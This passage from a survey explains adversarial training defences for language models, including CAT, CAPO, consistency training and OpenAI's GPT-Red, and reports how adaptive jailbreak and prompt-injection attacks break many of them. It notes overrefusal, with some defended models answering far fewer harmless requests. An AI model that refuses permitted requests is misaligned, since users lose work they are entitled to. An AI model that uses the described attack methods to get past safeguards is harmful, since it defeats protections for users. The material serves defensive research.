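In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) retrained models with several of these methods and attacked them again. GCG succeeded against their CAT version of Mistral-7B 32.5% of the time, nearly twice the original figure. MixAT, which combines embedding perturbations with real text attacks, did better. Attacks on the MixAT version of Zephyr succeeded 1.25% of the time, averaged over four kinds of attack, and the model still answered 97.5% of harmless requests.

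Their own addition, WARDEN, gives more weight to the training examples on which the attack does best. An example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ favours the hard examples more strongly. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 7.4 times as much weight as the first at τ = 1, but only 1.2 times as much at τ = 10. Adding WARDEN to CAPO on Mistral-7B cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% with little change in refusals. On Zephyr it cut the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so much of that gain may come from the model refusing more requests overall. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues also warn that reweighting known attacks does not guarantee protection from very different new ones.

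### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the model, to its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Let g(f(x)) be the whole model, split at the layer under attack. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses for comparison, the objective is

min over θ of max over δ of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ) ]

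The attacker raises the loss on the safe answer y and lowers it on the harmful answer ŷ, and the defender does the reverse, so the two compete over a single quantity, as in the original min-max problem. The attack takes 16 PGD steps, with an L2 budget of 6, at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24.

Perturbing a model's activations can put it directly into a state in which it would give a harmful answer, and training can then correct it. The defender therefore doesn't need to know which prompt would cause the failure, but still has to choose the harmful answers and may choose too narrow a range. For this reason, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a version without fixed harmful answers, and reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals. As with embeddings, it is unclear whether activations that no text could produce teach the model much about real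 attacks.

### Where distillation comes in

Adversarial training can damage a language model's ordinary behaviour, so a natural remedy is to keep its output probabilities close to those of the original model. CAPO does this indirectly. It drops CAT's ordinary conversations and compares the trained model f with a frozen copy of the original, f₀:

h = log[ f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x) ] − log[ f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x) ]

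The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so training pushes the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful answer's probability under attack towards about 7.4 times its value in the original model without an attack. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues describe this as implicitly minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

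CAPO's constraint is looser than ordinary distillation because it compares the probabilities of only two answers, and only on harmful requests. CAPO still preserved more harmless answers than CAT on Phi-3-Mini, 90% compared with 65%. A fourth attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, succeeded 17.5% of the time against CAPO but never against CAT.

#### Using the model as its own teacher

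Consistency training is much closer to the adversarial distillation of image classifiers. Many models refuse a harmful request when somebody asks directly but comply when the same request comes inside a jailbreak. The defender can therefore use the model's response to the direct request as the training target for the jailbroken one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the loss in the form of distillation with soft labels:

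T² · Σₜ D( p_clean, p_wrapped )

Here D is the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities for token t after the clean prompt and after the jailbroken one, both at temperature T. This is nearly the ARD loss, with the same model as teacher and student. One difference is that ARD attacks the current student at every step, while consistency training usually uses jailbreaks collected beforehand. The temperature in that paper is 1, so it doesn't use the high training temperature that defensive distillation relies on.

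In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried a version of consistency training that trains on the model's written answers. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate on one jailbreak test from 67.8% to 2.9%. The average rate over two such tests was 5.7%, but the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. Training the model to match its internal activations instead left attack success at 38.1%, and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. The testing included jailbreaks that were not in the training data, but nobody designed new ones against the trained models.

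Once training on stored answers has changed the model, it may also write things that never appear in those answers, and it gets no correction for them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the student write its own answer to the jailbreak. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, then reads the direct request and scores each token of that answer. The score is the log of the student's probability minus the log of the teacher's. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the difference is 3.9, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 60%, the difference is about −0.2, and little needs to change.

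They tested both versions with fixed jailbreaks and with an attacker that they trained separately against each defended model:

| Defence | Fixed jailbreaks, three models | Adaptive attacker, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32%, 38%, 36% | 97% |
| Training on stored answers | 0%, 4%, 0% | 5% |
| Training on the student's own answers | 0%, 0%, 1% | Near 0% |

(The abstract gives a less favourable figure for stored answers, equivalent to a 13% success rate.) The two defences performed almost equally against the fixed jailbreaks but differed against the adaptive attacker. Stored answers also reduced one model's accuracy to below 10% on three general tests.

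These results are encouraging because the attacker was trained against the model it attacked, but they come from small models and an attacker with seven billion parameters and a fixed amount of training. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) also trained attackers against each defended model, and reports that matching activations reduced the attackers' success.

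Consistency training uses a model's own responses as targets, so it depends on those responses already being good. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe, and they kept only prompts for which the model already refused the direct request.

#### Distilling safety instructions

In another use of distillation, the teacher sees instructions that the student doesn't. Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for small children, and told it to mention the fact where it applied. The student saw only the user's question and learned to answer as the teacher would. For two of the three models, this student raised relevant hazards on subjects not covered in training more reliably than a student trained on stored answers. For the third, it did about as well.

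Those experiments measured whether the model identified a hazard and whether it refused harmless questions. The adaptive attacker was used only on the models trained with jailbreaks, so these results don't show whether a model trained to follow safety instructions without seeing them would keep following them when someone tries to persuade it not to.

### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences for language models. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The attacks used gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attack most likely to work and gave it plenty of computation.

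| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | 95% or more |
| Training on attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter models | 4 | 71% for one, 90% to 94% for three |
| Checks based on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The three trained defences were Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which target prompt injection. Reinforcement learning broke Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tested. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign on a standard set of prompt injections was 2%, and the evolutionary search raised this to 96%.

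MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3 70B, so comparing the two models shows the effect of the training. In the researchers' own tests, a fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time on the original model and 5% on the trained one. Training slowed the evolutionary search, raising the median successful attack from 14 queries to 37, but hardly reduced its success rate, which fell from 100% to 96%.

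Gradient masking would not have helped these defences much, because the most effective attacks used no gradients. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend the other three kinds. Human participants did best. Together they broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search broke 69%, although the humans had the advantage of many independent attempts.

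Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the trained defences to training with fixed or weak attacks. They point out that adversarial training of image classifiers brought real robustness only when the attack ran inside the training loop. R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training do run the attack inside the loop, but none of them was among the twelve defences tested, so the study provides little direct evidence about them. Xhonneux and colleagues did try one published adaptive attack on Phi-3-Mini, and its success rate fell from 100% to 0% after CAT, but its inventors had not designed it around CAT. PAIR's success against some of the CAT models is reason enough not to assume that the three methods would have withstood the attacks Nasr and colleagues used.

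### OpenAI's adversarially trained models

Developers have started using adversarial training in their products. In December 2025, OpenAI announced an adversarially trained model for the agent in its Atlas browser, after automated tests found a new class of prompt injection.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes the same approach on a much larger scale. GPT-Red is a language model that attacks other models. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning alongside a group of defender models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. In a test on GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

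OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On the company's hardest benchmark for such attacks, it failed one sixth as often as the best model released four months earlier. One class of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now worked less than 10%. OpenAI also reports no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals, though it gives no figures for either.

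The 0.05% success rate was measured on new scenarios, but with the same attacker that supplied the training data. An attacker retrained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. Other attacks can succeed far more often, as one class still works up to 10% of the time. The 0.05% is also an average per attempt, so if attempts were independent, someone who made 2,000 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.
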